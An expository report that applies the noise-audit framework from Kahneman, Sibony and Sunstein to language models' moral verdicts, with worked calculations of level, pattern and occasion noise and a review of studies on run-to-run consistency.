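# Level, pattern and occasion noise in the moral verdicts of language models

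## What a noise audit measures, and how it applies to language models

A noise audit is a study in which many judges give verdicts on the same cases and a researcher measures how much the verdicts vary. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the method widely known in *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), a book about courts, hospitals, insurers and other places where one professional can stand in for another. A "judge" in this sense is anyone or anything that gives a verdict, including a large language model when a person describes a quarrel with her sister and asks who was in the wrong. The answers to such questions can differ from one model to the next and from one request to the next, and a noise audit sorts these differences by source.

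### Noise and bias

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat a judgment as a measurement, with the mind as the instrument. Bias is the average of the instrument's errors. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), a summary of the book for cancer doctors, describes noise as unwanted variation among readings that should be identical.

Suppose a woman weighs 150 pounds. A bathroom scale that reads 155 every morning has a bias of five pounds and no noise. A scale that reads 146, 150 and 154 on three tries is noisy but has no bias, because its errors cancel out. Kahneman (2021) says in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* that cheap scales are likely to be both biased and noisy. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, so the two count equally towards total error.

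If the woman does not know her true weight, she has no way to tell that the first scale is wrong. She can find out that the second one is noisy just by stepping on it three times. The noise audit exploits this. Kahneman described the procedure to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*: take people who do interchangeable work, give them all the same realistic problem, ask for a precise answer such as a sum of money, and look at the spread. Nobody needs to know the correct answer. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, and the audit found something closer to 55 percent. (Whether "noise" keeps its meaning where there may be no correct answer at all, as some philosophers hold about morality, is a harder matter.)

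The definition counts only "unwanted" variability as noise. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, and that he was thinking mainly of organisations that ought to speak with one voice. Sunstein's later article, *The outrage heuristic*, uses "unjustified" instead, which is stricter, because an organisation may not want two of its judges to differ even when each has defensible reasons for the verdict. Under either definition, someone has to decide which variation counts as noise before measuring it.

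### The 1981 sentencing study

The book's best-known example comes from American criminal courts. In the autumn of 1979, interviewers asked 264 federal district judges to sentence invented offenders. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) analysed the sentences given by 208 of these judges.

Each judge read sixteen cards. A card gave seven facts: the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age, his criminal record, whether he led the crime or followed others, whether he pleaded guilty or went to trial, the amount of money, and either the use of a weapon or membership of a criminal organisation. One card described a robber between 18 and 24 with no record, who followed others, pleaded guilty, and took part in a robbery that brought in under $1,000 and left a victim seriously injured. The judges could choose any combination of prison, supervised time and a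 fine, and they had to name the sentence the offender should actually serve.

The average prison term across the sixteen cases was seven years. Kahneman wrote in his 2021 article that two judges picked at random differed on the same crime by more than 3.5 years on average. Clancy and colleagues report their results as shares of variance instead. The host of the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains said that the judges were unanimous about prison in only three of the sixteen cases, and that in one case with an average term of 8.5 years, the sentences ran up to life.

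Clancy and colleagues gave judges seven facts on a card, fewer than a real court hears. They conceded that judges might disagree less with more information, and asked readers to treat the figures as indications only. In a recent Polish audit, *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, Uhl and Pickett (2026) used an examination in which 232 judicial candidates each spent up to 390 minutes on the same court file of more than 100 pages, with their careers at stake. Some candidates gave the defendant a small fine and others a long prison term. Thin descriptions may therefore have added to the disagreement in the 1981 study, but they are very unlikely to be the only cause.

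### Level, pattern and occasion noise

System noise is the total variation among verdicts on the same cases. It has several sources, which the sixteen cards help to distinguish.

Some judges are harsher on average than others. One gives an average of five years over the sixteen cases, and another gives nine. This variation is called *level noise*. In the 1981 data, differences between the judges' averages accounted for 21% of the variance in prison terms, while the facts on the cards accounted for 45%.

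Two judges can also disagree even if their average sentences are the same. One may sentence robbers harshly and fraudsters leniently, while the other does the reverse. This is *pattern noise*, the stable reactions of particular judges to particular cases. Clancy and colleagues found that interactions between the judge and a single fact on the card made up 22.8% of the variance in prison terms, and about half of that (11.7 points) came from the type of crime. The judges evidently held different views on how serious white-collar crime is compared with robbery. Level and pattern noise together made the identity of the judge matter about as much as the main features of the crime and the criminal.

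*Occasion noise* is variation within one judge. The same judge, given the same card on another day, might pass a different sentence because she is tired, in a good mood, or affected by the weather. The *Big Brains* episode mentions a study of a million and a half judicial decisions in which sentences were harsher in the days after the local football team lost. The 1981 interviewers never gave a judge the same card twice, so they could not measure occasion noise. Clancy and colleagues knew this, and illustrated the idea with made-up numbers in which Judge Y gives five years for identical cases on three occasions, while Judge X gives three, then four, then two. Their real figures cannot show whether a judge who was unusually severe on one card holds a settled view about that sort of offender or read the card at a bad moment.

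The Polish audit used an even simpler design, with one case and one sentence from each candidate. It can show that system noise is large, but it can't separate level, pattern and occasion noise. A candidate who chose a long prison term might be severe in general, severe towards this kind of defendant, or more severe than usual that day.

The 2021 book treats occasion noise as part of pattern noise, as Wahid and colleagues also note. Slides published by the National Academies list the two as separate categories. This report follows the slides and uses "pattern noise" only for the stable part. The two are often hard to separate in practice with human judges, because few busy professionals will take the same test twice, and those who do may remember their first answers. Repeating the test is much easier with language models.

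The variation these terms describe can still have causes. Clancy and colleagues traced about 40% of the differences in the judges' average prison terms to their views on the aims of punishment, their politics and their region; southern judges were markedly harsher. Judges also disagreed about how severe a given sentence was, so two of them could agree on the gravity of a crime and still hand down different terms. Similarly, if one model gives more sixes than another when rating the wrongness of conduct from 1 to 7, the difference may reflect a stricter standard or only a different use of the scale.

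### Carrying the terms over to language models

The parts of the sentencing study have fairly direct counterparts:

| | 1981 study | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | one federal judge | one model, in one version and setting |
| Case | a card with seven facts | a described dilemma, its morally relevant facts fixed |
| Verdict | prison time, supervised time, a fine | "at fault" or "not at fault", or a rating |
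| Occasion | a second sitting, which the study lacked | a run: a fresh request with an identical prompt |

The last row applies less obviously to a computer program, which has no moods and is not affected by football results. Sunstein, on *Big Brains*, said that algorithms are not noisy because they "spit out the same answer every time". That is true of a fixed formula, such as a score for the risk that a defendant will flee, but a language model can usually give different answers to the same prompt.

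A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Two runs with the same prompt can therefore diverge at any draw. Many current models write out reasoning before they reach a verdict, and one different word early in the reasoning can change the rest of the argument.

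*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much the draw can stray from the likeliest token. The software divides each score by the temperature before it converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A model whose verdict depends on a single token might have a 60% chance of answering "guilty" and a 40% chance of answering "innocent" at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 69 to 31, and at temperature 2 about 55 to 45. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so this model would answer "guilty" every time. A low temperature can therefore make verdicts look steady even when the underlying preference is only 60 to 40.

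In practice, even temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) note in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* that some models still vary at that setting when the experimenter also fixes the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports that accuracy shifted by up to 15% between runs that should have been identical. The suspected cause is that providers process many users' requests together to save computing power. So occasion noise in a model comes from deliberate random draws and, to a lesser and less visible extent, from the hardware and software that run the model.

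The first row of the table also has a problem, because one model name can refer to several judges. A developer can retrain a model, rewrite the standing instructions that precede the user's message, or change a default setting, all without changing the model's name. The updated model may be more lenient overall, or harder on lies and softer on broken promises, so it counts as a new judge in an audit. A researcher who collects verdicts over several months without recording the version will mistake differences between versions for occasion noise, and so will an ordinary user who asks the same question in March and again in June.

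Temperature is part of the judge's description for the same reason. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the model and the temperature as fixed choices and the reruns as random repetitions. Averaging over more reruns reduces the random error but does not remove the effect of the chosen model and temperature. Researchers can see that effect only by comparing several models and settings.

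A noise figure means little without a description of the cases behind it. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used 500 questions from US federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented, so trained lawyers had already disagreed about each question. Answers to such questions should vary more than verdicts on plain wrongs. The wording of each case must also stay fixed within an audit. If the wording changes while the facts stay the same, any change in the answer is *wording variation*, which is separate from occasion noise because the model no longer receives the same text.

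Researchers have already split the variation in language models' answers this way outside morality, under other names. *Machine individuality* (2026) had models rate words repeatedly on 14 scales, including the age at which people learn a word. Its "bias" is a model's tendency to rate high or low across all words, which the 2021 book calls level noise. Its "idiosyncrasy" is pattern noise, and the remaining variation between repetitions is occasion noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asked each model the same question under ten random seeds, then under thirty wordings, and compared both spreads with the spread between models. It treats the differences between models as the "cultural signal" and the other two spreads as nuisance, whereas an audit of moral verdicts would count the differences between models as level and pattern noise. The study also has a sensible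 rule for refusals: when a model returns fewer than two valid answers, the spread is undefined, not zero. In a moral audit, this rule would avoid treating a model's refusal to judge a case all ten times as evidence that its moral view is stable.

### Moral deference

Moral deference means accepting a moral verdict because a judge gave it, without working it out oneself. A person defers to a model when they take "you were at fault" as settled because the model said so, but not when they ask it for arguments and then weigh them.

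The woman who quarrelled with her sister asks a model once, and it answers that she was at fault. Another run might have cleared her, in which case the verdict she is about to act on depends partly on a random draw. Or this model might blame her a hundred times in a row while a rival model would clear her just as reliably, in which case the verdict depends on which app she used. The rival might be milder with everyone, or only with people who quarrel over money. Even if every model blamed her on every run, they could all share the same error, which no measure of scatter would reveal. She can't see any of this from a single answer. Which kind of noise, if any, gives her a reason not to defer to the model?

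## Computing the three components from a table of verdicts

To separate level, pattern and occasion noise, a researcher needs a table of every model's verdicts on every case over several runs. The arithmetic is short, but results from small tables are misleading unless the researcher corrects them.

Every model has to judge every case, because a model that saw only trivial quarrels would look lenient. Using the same cases also makes small differences easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models get different problems and each solves about half, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If they get the same problems, 8 points are enough. Averaging over many runs of each of those same problems lowers the threshold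 to 2 to 4 points.

In a complete table, every verdict is the sum of four parts:

verdict = case mean + model's level + model-by-case deviation + run residual

$$x_{mcr} = \bar{x}_c + L_m + P_{mc} + e_{mcr}$$

Let $x_{mcr}$ be the verdict of model *m* on case *c* in run *r*. The case mean is the average of all verdicts on the case. A model's level is its overall average minus the average of all the models. The model-by-case deviation is the model's average on one case minus the sum of the case mean and the model's level. The run residual is the verdict in a single run minus the model's average on that case.

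The last three parts are noise. If the researcher squares each of them and averages the squares over the whole table, the results add up:

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2 + \text{occasion noise}^2$$

The squares of the three noises add up because the deviations of each kind sum to zero, the levels across the models and the residuals within each set of runs. The noises themselves are standard deviations, in rating points, and do not add up. The 2021 book's formula, as Wahid and colleagues give it, combines the pattern and occasion terms into one.

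Differences between case means do not count as noise, because some cases should get worse ratings than others, as a theft should compared with a forgotten birthday. Wang's formula, which covers one model at a time, splits the total variance into variation between questions and variation between reruns of the same question. In an audit of moral verdicts, only the variation between reruns would count as noise.

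### A worked example

Suppose three models rate how wrong an action is in each of four cases, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10. The cases are a forgotten birthday, a white lie, an unpaid loan and a theft from a parent. Each model rates each case twice. All the numbers are invented.

| | Birthday | Lie | Loan | Theft | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 3.5 |
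| Model B | 0, 2 | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 4.5 |
| Model C | 2, 4 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 8, 10 | 5.5 |
| Case mean | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4.5 |

*Level.* The models' averages are 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and the overall average is 4.5, so the levels are −1, 0 and +1. The average of their squares is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.667.

*Pattern.* Model A gives the white lie an average of 2. The case mean is 4 and Model A is generally one point milder than the others, so the expected figure is 3, and the deviation is −1. The same calculation for every model and case gives this table:

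| | Birthday | Lie | Loan | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Eight of the twelve entries are 1 or −1, so the average square is 8 / 12 = 0.667.

*Occasion.* The two runs in each pair differ by two points, so each lies one point from the pair's average. The average squared distance is 1.0.

The three components add up to 0.667 + 0.667 + 1.0 = 2.333. The researcher can check this total by computing the variance of the verdicts on each case and averaging the results. The six verdicts on the birthday (1, 3, 0, 2, 2, 4) have an average squared distance of 1.667 from their mean of 2. The figures for the lie, the loan and the theft are 3, 1.667 and 3, so the average of all four is also 2.333. System noise is the square root of 2.333, about 1.5 rating points.

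*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* computes the spread between models separately for each question, which does not separate level noise from pattern noise. In the example, this would give variances of 0.667, 2, 0.667 and 2. Their average, 1.333, is the sum of the level and pattern components.

### Generalizability theory and the corrected estimates

The method behind this split comes from *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and N. Rajaratnam introduced in 1963, decades before the 2021 book, to assess how reliable a measurement such as an examination mark is. A pupil's mark depends on the pupil, but also on the questions, the marker and the day of marking. Each of these sources of variation is called a *facet*, and the method is used to estimate how much variance comes from each facet and from their combinations.

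Generalizability theory lets the researcher decide what the measurement is for. In a noise audit of moral verdicts, the aim is to measure how wrong the conduct was, so the case takes the place of the pupil, and the models and runs are the facets. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied benchmarks on which one language model marks the answers of others. There the models under test take the place of the pupil, so the benchmark should detect stable differences between them.

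The theory's main use here is to correct the plain split, which treats the two runs as the model's entire behaviour, although they are only a small sample of the answers it could have given. The two runs always lie close to their own average because it is calculated from them, so the plain figure for occasion noise is too low. That average also still contains some chance variation, which inflates the figure for pattern noise.

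The correction uses *mean squares*. For each source of variation, the researcher sums the squared deviations over all 24 verdicts and divides by the degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that are free to vary.

1. *Runs.* Each of the 24 verdicts lies one point from the average of its pair, so the sum is 24. Once one deviation in a pair is known, so is the other, which leaves 12 degrees of freedom. The mean square is 24 / 12 = 2.0, and this is the estimate of occasion noise squared.
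2. *Models by cases.* The squared deviations in the pattern table sum to 8. Each entry stands for two runs, which makes 16. With three models and four cases there are (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom, so the mean square is 2.667. Subtracting the mean square for runs and dividing by the two runs gives (2.667 − 2.0) / 2 = 0.333 for pattern noise squared.
3. *Models.* The squared levels sum to 2. Each model gave eight verdicts, which makes 16, and there are two degrees of freedom, so the mean square is 8. Subtracting the mean square for models by cases and dividing by eight verdicts gives (8 − 2.667) / 8 = 0.667 for level noise squared.

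| | Plain split | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise² | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Pattern noise² | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Occasion noise² | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| System noise² | 2.333 | 3.0 |

The plain split makes pattern noise look as large as level noise and two-thirds as large as occasion noise. After the correction, pattern noise is the smallest of the three and occasion noise is six times as large. (Level noise stays at 0.667 only because two corrections happen to cancel out in this example.)

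Run noise alone would produce about 0.5 of the 0.667 that the plain split reports as pattern noise squared. If single runs have a variance of 2.0, the average of two runs has a variance of 1.0. The three models' averages would therefore scatter even if the models had no stable reactions to particular cases. Because only 6 of the 12 entries in the pattern table are free to vary, the plain split would then report a pattern noise squared of about 1.0 × 6 / 12 = 0.5. With twenty runs per case instead of two, run noise would add only 0.05.

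*Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the same problem with test scores. In its simulation, the uncorrected estimate of how much models differ in ability is too high by the average squared error of the individual ability estimates. This excess shrinks as the test gets longer, because each model's ability is estimated more precisely. A longer test does not improve the estimate of how models react to particular questions, because each new question brings its own unknown reaction. That estimate improves only with repeated runs on the same question.

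### Why one run per case is not enough

If each model judges each case only once, as each judge did in the 1981 sentencing study, the researcher has no pairs of verdicts to compare and so cannot compute the mean square for runs. The pattern table then contains both the models' stable reactions to particular cases and occasion noise.

The example shows how much the estimate of pattern noise can depend on which verdict is used from each pair. A researcher who had only the first verdicts would compute a pattern noise squared of 0.667. Another researcher, who had the other verdict from some of the pairs (3, 1, 5, 5 for Model A, 0, 6, 5, 7 for Model B and 2, 4, 6, 10 for Model C), would compute 1.889, almost three times as high. The models, the cases and the models' levels (−1, 0 and +1) are the same in both tables. Either researcher might interpret the result as evidence that each model has a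 distinctive moral outlook.

Psychologists who study taste face the same difficulty with human raters. Their "beholder index" measures how much of the meaningful variation in ratings comes from private taste, meaning one person's stable liking for particular faces or voices. Private taste is the same thing as pattern noise. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* notes that the index requires at least two sets of ratings from each person. The participants in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* therefore rated the same artworks and faces in two sessions.

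Anand ran each combination of model, question and judge three times, because one run is not enough to measure the noise between runs. In an audit of 628 papers, Anand found that fewer than one in four stated whether the authors had run their evaluation more than once, so readers of most of them could not check for this noise.

Repeated requests do not always produce newly generated answers either. The service through which Anand sent requests to the models stored earlier answers and returned them when a request was repeated. At first, 99.8% of the repeated requests returned identical copies, and run noise appeared to be zero. Anand noticed only because each answer carried an identification number. In an audit of moral verdicts, the same fault would make every model look perfectly consistent, and all of its run noise would be counted as pattern noise.

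Even a true zero for run noise is weak evidence that the verdicts are good. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a small pilot in which a model marked the same 20 responses twice and gave identical scores. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, and it would have been the same however bad the marking was.

### Why three models are too few

More runs improve the estimate of occasion noise, and runs are inexpensive. They improve the estimate of level noise much less, because level noise is the spread between the models' average verdicts. With three models there are only three averages, and therefore two degrees of freedom, however many cases the models judge.

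The averages in the example are 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. Dividing the sum of their squared deviations by the two degrees of freedom gives a variance of 1.0. If models' averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true variance runs from 0.27 to about 39. A variance on a scale from 0 to 10 cannot exceed 25, so the upper limit rules out no possible value. With ten models and the same observed variance, the interval would run from 0.47 to 3.3, which is still wide.

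Much larger studies also have this problem. Anand tested 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) and collected about 350,000 judgments. The uncertainty in the variance between systems was still more than 100% of the estimate. The smallest difference that the benchmark could detect does not depend on that variance, and it was known to within about 7%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* simulates the same problem with wordings instead of models. The simulation estimated a reliability coefficient 200 times, each time from 210 responses and three phrasings of the marking instructions, and the middle 90% of the estimates ranged from 0.667 to 0.988.

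The interval around a variance component extends much further above the estimate than below it, so an ordinary standard error does not show much of the uncertainty. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* therefore gives no standard errors for its variance components.

The choice of models matters as well as their number. Anand's panel of nine judges included one deliberately weak model and one outdated one. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Anand estimated the highest reliability a single judge could reach as 0.600 using all nine models and 0.798 using only the six current ones. A level noise figure for "language models" in general likewise depends on which models are included.

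Some researchers avoid the problem by asking a narrower question. In generalizability theory, a facet is *random* if the researcher could have used any other set of the same size, and *fixed* if the set contains everything of interest. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* treats its raters as fixed because it concerns only two kinds, older adults and the people who answered on their behalf. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, also treats the models as fixed, on the grounds that the differences between them are systematic rather than due to chance.

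Someone who wants to know whether the three apps on her phone differ can do the same. She needs the levels of those three models (−1, 0 and +1) and enough runs and cases to estimate them reliably. Only someone who wants to know how much models in general differ in severity needs a large sample of models. Model developers train on similar data and copy each other's methods, so even a long list of models may not approximate a random sample.

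### Yes/no verdicts

The formula's assumptions fit some verdicts better than others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* lists them for its own, more elaborate split: repeated runs must be interchangeable, and the effects must add up and be independent of each other. The effects add up less well near the end of a scale, because a strict model that gives a theft the maximum rating of 10 cannot rate a murder higher. The problem is greater when the only verdicts are "at fault" and "not at fault", because every answer is then at an end of the scale.

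Occasion noise is still easy to compute. If a model condemns someone in a fraction *p* of its runs on a case, the variance of a single verdict is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for a model that is evenly split, 0.24 for one that condemns in 60% of runs, and zero for one that always gives the same verdict. Averaging this variance over models and cases gives the square of occasion noise.

For the disagreement between two models, there is a simpler method than variances. Let *b* be the number of cases that only the first model condemns, and *c* the number that only the second condemns. The models disagree on *b* + *c* cases, and these divide as follows:

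$$b + c = \underbrace{|b - c|}_{\text{level}} + \underbrace{2\min(b, c)}_{\text{pattern}}$$

If the first model were simply stricter, it would condemn every case that the second condemns and some others, so *c*, the number of cases that only the second condemns, would be zero. Each such case is therefore evidence against a simple difference in strictness. It can be paired with a case that only the first condemns, and the pair has no effect on the difference between the models' totals. These pairs are the pattern part, and the remaining cases that only the first condemns are the level part.

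Suppose two models judge ten cases and agree on six. If the first model condemns seven people and the second condemns three of the same seven, then *b* = 4 and *c* = 0, and all the disagreement is level. Someone who knows that the first model is stricter can allow for it. If each model instead condemns five people, and only three of them are the same, then *b* = 2 and *c* = 2, and all the disagreement is pattern. The models are then equally strict on average, so knowing how strict they are does not help someone predict which of them will condemn her.

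The usual agreement statistics do not show this difference. Cohen's kappa, which Stanford AIMS Lab recommends for categorical verdicts, measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It is 0.31 in the first version and 0.20 in the second, but it does not measure the direction of the disagreements.

The variance formula can mislead here. If a researcher codes the verdicts in the first version as 0 and 1 and applies the plain split, level noise squared is 0.04 and pattern noise squared is 0.06. More than half of the disagreement appears as pattern noise, although one model is simply stricter than the other. This happens because the formula counts any departure from a uniform gap between the models as pattern noise, and yes/no verdicts cannot differ by 0.4 of a condemnation on every case. For ratings in ordered categories, Stanford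 AIMS Lab describes a remedy that estimates an underlying scale of severity and the thresholds at which each judge moves from one category to the next. A strict judge then has a lower threshold for blame. For two models and a short list of cases, counting *b* and *c* is easier to follow.

The count cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise if each model judged each case only once. Two copies of the same model, whose verdicts on the same borderline cases vary from run to run, would disagree in both directions about equally often, and the formula would count most of this disagreement as pattern noise. A researcher can reduce the problem by taking each model's majority verdict over several runs before counting.

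### A noise audit of human labels

Research on AI has already used Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's terms, though with people as the judges. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) examined the human answers against which developers score their models. These answers concern everyday facts rather than morality, but the audit shows how much the results depend on the definitions.

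Three doctoral students and three researchers involved in the study labelled 2,379 questions about camping, travelling abroad, bad weather and visits to the dentist, such as whether it takes an hour to set up a small tent. Separately, 244 paid online workers judged whether 2,000 short sentences were plausible, with five workers per sentence. "He drinks milk" is easy to judge, but the workers disagreed about "A dog plays volleyball", which Kejriwal and colleagues suggest athletic dog owners may have found plausible.

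Their level noise is the standard deviation of the labellers' averages, as in the worked example. Their first definition of pattern noise is the standard deviation of the *questions'* averages, which instead measures how much the cases differ from each other. For the three models above it would be 1.8 rating points, the standard deviation of the case means 2, 4, 5 and 7, and it would still be 1.8 if the models agreed perfectly on those ratings. Kejriwal and colleagues noticed the problem. If everybody agrees that 60 sentences out of 100 are plausible, this measure is 0.49, and if everybody agrees on 90, it is 0.3.

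Kejriwal and colleagues therefore added a modified measure of pattern noise. They took the standard deviation of the labels for each question, then the standard deviation of those values across questions. The result is zero when all the labellers agree, as it should be. But it is also zero when they split three to two on every question, because the amount of disagreement is then the same for each one. Kejriwal and colleagues accept this low value for uniform disagreement because they think pattern noise should capture differences between questions.

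Pattern noise in the sense used here is part of what they call the residual, not of either of these figures. The residual is the variance left after subtracting the squares of level noise and of the first kind of pattern noise from the total. It also includes occasion noise, and the two cannot be separated because nobody labelled the same question twice in the same format.

Kejriwal and colleagues describe the residual as roughly equal to level noise, but they report the residual as a variance and level noise as a standard deviation. For the camping questions in multiple-choice form, level noise was 0.0636 and the residual was 0.0589. Squaring the level noise gives 0.0040, so the residual is about fifteen times as large. The residual was larger than squared level noise in all eight sets of questions, by a factor ranging from about 1.8 for bad weather in multiple-choice form to more than 100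 in two of the true/false sets. The corrected comparison supports their main finding, that the labellers had similar averages but disagreed about particular questions, more strongly than their own comparison does.

Among the online workers, level noise fell when Kejriwal and colleagues left out those who had labelled only a few sentences. At least part of the fall is probably due to a reduction in the inflation that the corrected estimates remove, rather than to experienced workers sharing a standard. The average of ten yes/no labels can easily come out at 0.3 or 0.7 depending on which sentences the worker happened to get, whereas the average of a hundred varies much less.

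The disagreement also affected how good a language model appeared to be. Kejriwal and colleagues gave ChatGPT 100 sentences on which all five workers agreed, 100 on which one dissented, and 100 on which they split three to two. Its accuracy was 95%, 90% and 70% against the majority label, and 95%, 86% and 76% against the official answers published with the sentences. On the most disputed sentences, the same answers scored six points higher against the official answers than against the majority label, though both are reasonable answer keys.

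## Variation when the same prompt is run again

A model can return different verdicts on the same prompt for three reasons: the software draws words at random, the computers that run the model introduce small numerical differences, and the developer may change the model without announcing it. Only the first two produce occasion noise, because a changed model counts as a new judge. However, researchers can't tell from two conflicting verdicts alone which of these caused the difference.

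### Where the variation comes from

*Random draws.* A model that has a 60% chance of answering "guilty" and a 40% chance of answering "innocent" at temperature 1 will give the same verdict in all three of three runs 28% of the time. At temperature 0.4, the chances become about 73% and 27%, and all three verdicts match 41% of the time. The studies of moral verdicts below used temperatures of 0.4 and 1, so a higher rate of agreement in one of them does not show that its models are more consistent.

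The same prompt can produce different words even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the word with the highest score. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. The order can depend on how many requests the provider processes together. If two words have almost equal scores, a change in the last digits can make the software pick the other one.

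Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested this on their own server. They ran an open model on software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size, and repeatedly sent the model the same 100 requests to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem. Two runs gave the same complete ranking 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle, but 89.3% of the time when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. Server load alone can therefore cause this kind of instability. Zhu and Zhang do not claim that load explains the instability of commercial services, where outsiders cannot see how busy the servers are.

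Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put twenty established moral dilemmas to ten models. Between two rounds of data collection, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse two veterinary dilemmas, with no announcement or change of name. With reasoning switched off, it refused nearly all requests to rate these two dilemmas, but in the same period it refused none of 480 requests made with a fixed reasoning budget.

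Choosing a dated version of a model only partly prevents this variation. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Zhu and Zhang cite, a fixed model ID guarantees the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training) but not the same serving software. Some providers attach a "fingerprint" to each answer to identify the system that produced it. In one day of Zhu and Zhang's tests, OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints, and answers with matching fingerprints agreed no more often than answers with different ones (85.4% against 88.4%).

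A researcher can look for such changes by comparing repeats a few hours apart with repeats several days apart. If the model is drifting, agreement should fall as the gap grows. Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 ranking requests to one commercial model five times a day on two days. Median agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days. In a second round, spread over five days, it was 81.5% within a day and 81.0% between days. So nearly all the instability appeared within a single day. One of the five days was less consistent than the rest (78.0%), and nothing they recorded beforehand distinguished it from the others.

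### Repeated verdicts on moral cases

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides the main evidence for everyday quarrels. It uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged every post three times at temperature 0.4. They could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

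| Model | Same verdict in all three runs | Two runs agree (approximate) | Mean normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% | 97.4% | 0.043 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.8% | 95.9% | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.2% | 93.5% | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 86.6% | 91.1% | 0.157 |

The second column of figures makes the results comparable with studies that ran each prompt only twice. When three runs are not unanimous, they nearly always split two to one, and two of the three possible pairs then disagree. DeepSeek's runs were not unanimous on 13.4% of cases, so about 9% of its pairs disagreed. A flip rate also compares two verdicts, so the smaller figure is the fairer baseline for it. (In 40 cases there was no majority at all, because the three runs gave three different verdicts.)

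The last column comes from a separate test, in which each model judged 200 randomly chosen posts 15 times. *Normalised entropy* measures how widely the verdicts on one case spread over the available categories. If $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave verdict *k*, and there are *K* possible verdicts, then

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Normalized entropy is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs divide equally among all five categories. If 12 of the 15 runs blame the other person and 3 blame no one, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500. Dividing by log 5, which is 1.609, gives 0.31. A split of 14 to 1 gives 0.15.

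DeepSeek's mean of 0.157 could therefore come from a 14-to-1 split on every case, or from perfect agreement on half the cases and a 12-to-3 split on the other half. Either way, three runs picked at random from the fifteen would fail to match on at least a fifth of cases, more than the 13.4% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in the full set. The 200 posts may have been harder than average for DeepSeek. Both tests still rank the four models in the same order.

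Huang has repeat data over longer gaps. Two versions of the questionnaire shared some prompts, and three models answered these twice at temperature 1. The prompts allowed only two answers, such as "yes" and "no" or A and B.

| Model, reasoning off | Time between runs | Pairs of answers | Same answer | Occasion noise² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% | 0.012 |
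| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% | 0.006 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% | 0.072 |

The last column is calculated from the yes/no formula. If a model gives one of the two answers with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. The square of occasion noise is therefore half the share of pairs that disagree, and it can be at most 0.25. Luna, the newest of the three models, had about six times the squared occasion noise of Haiku and almost twelve times that of Sonnet.

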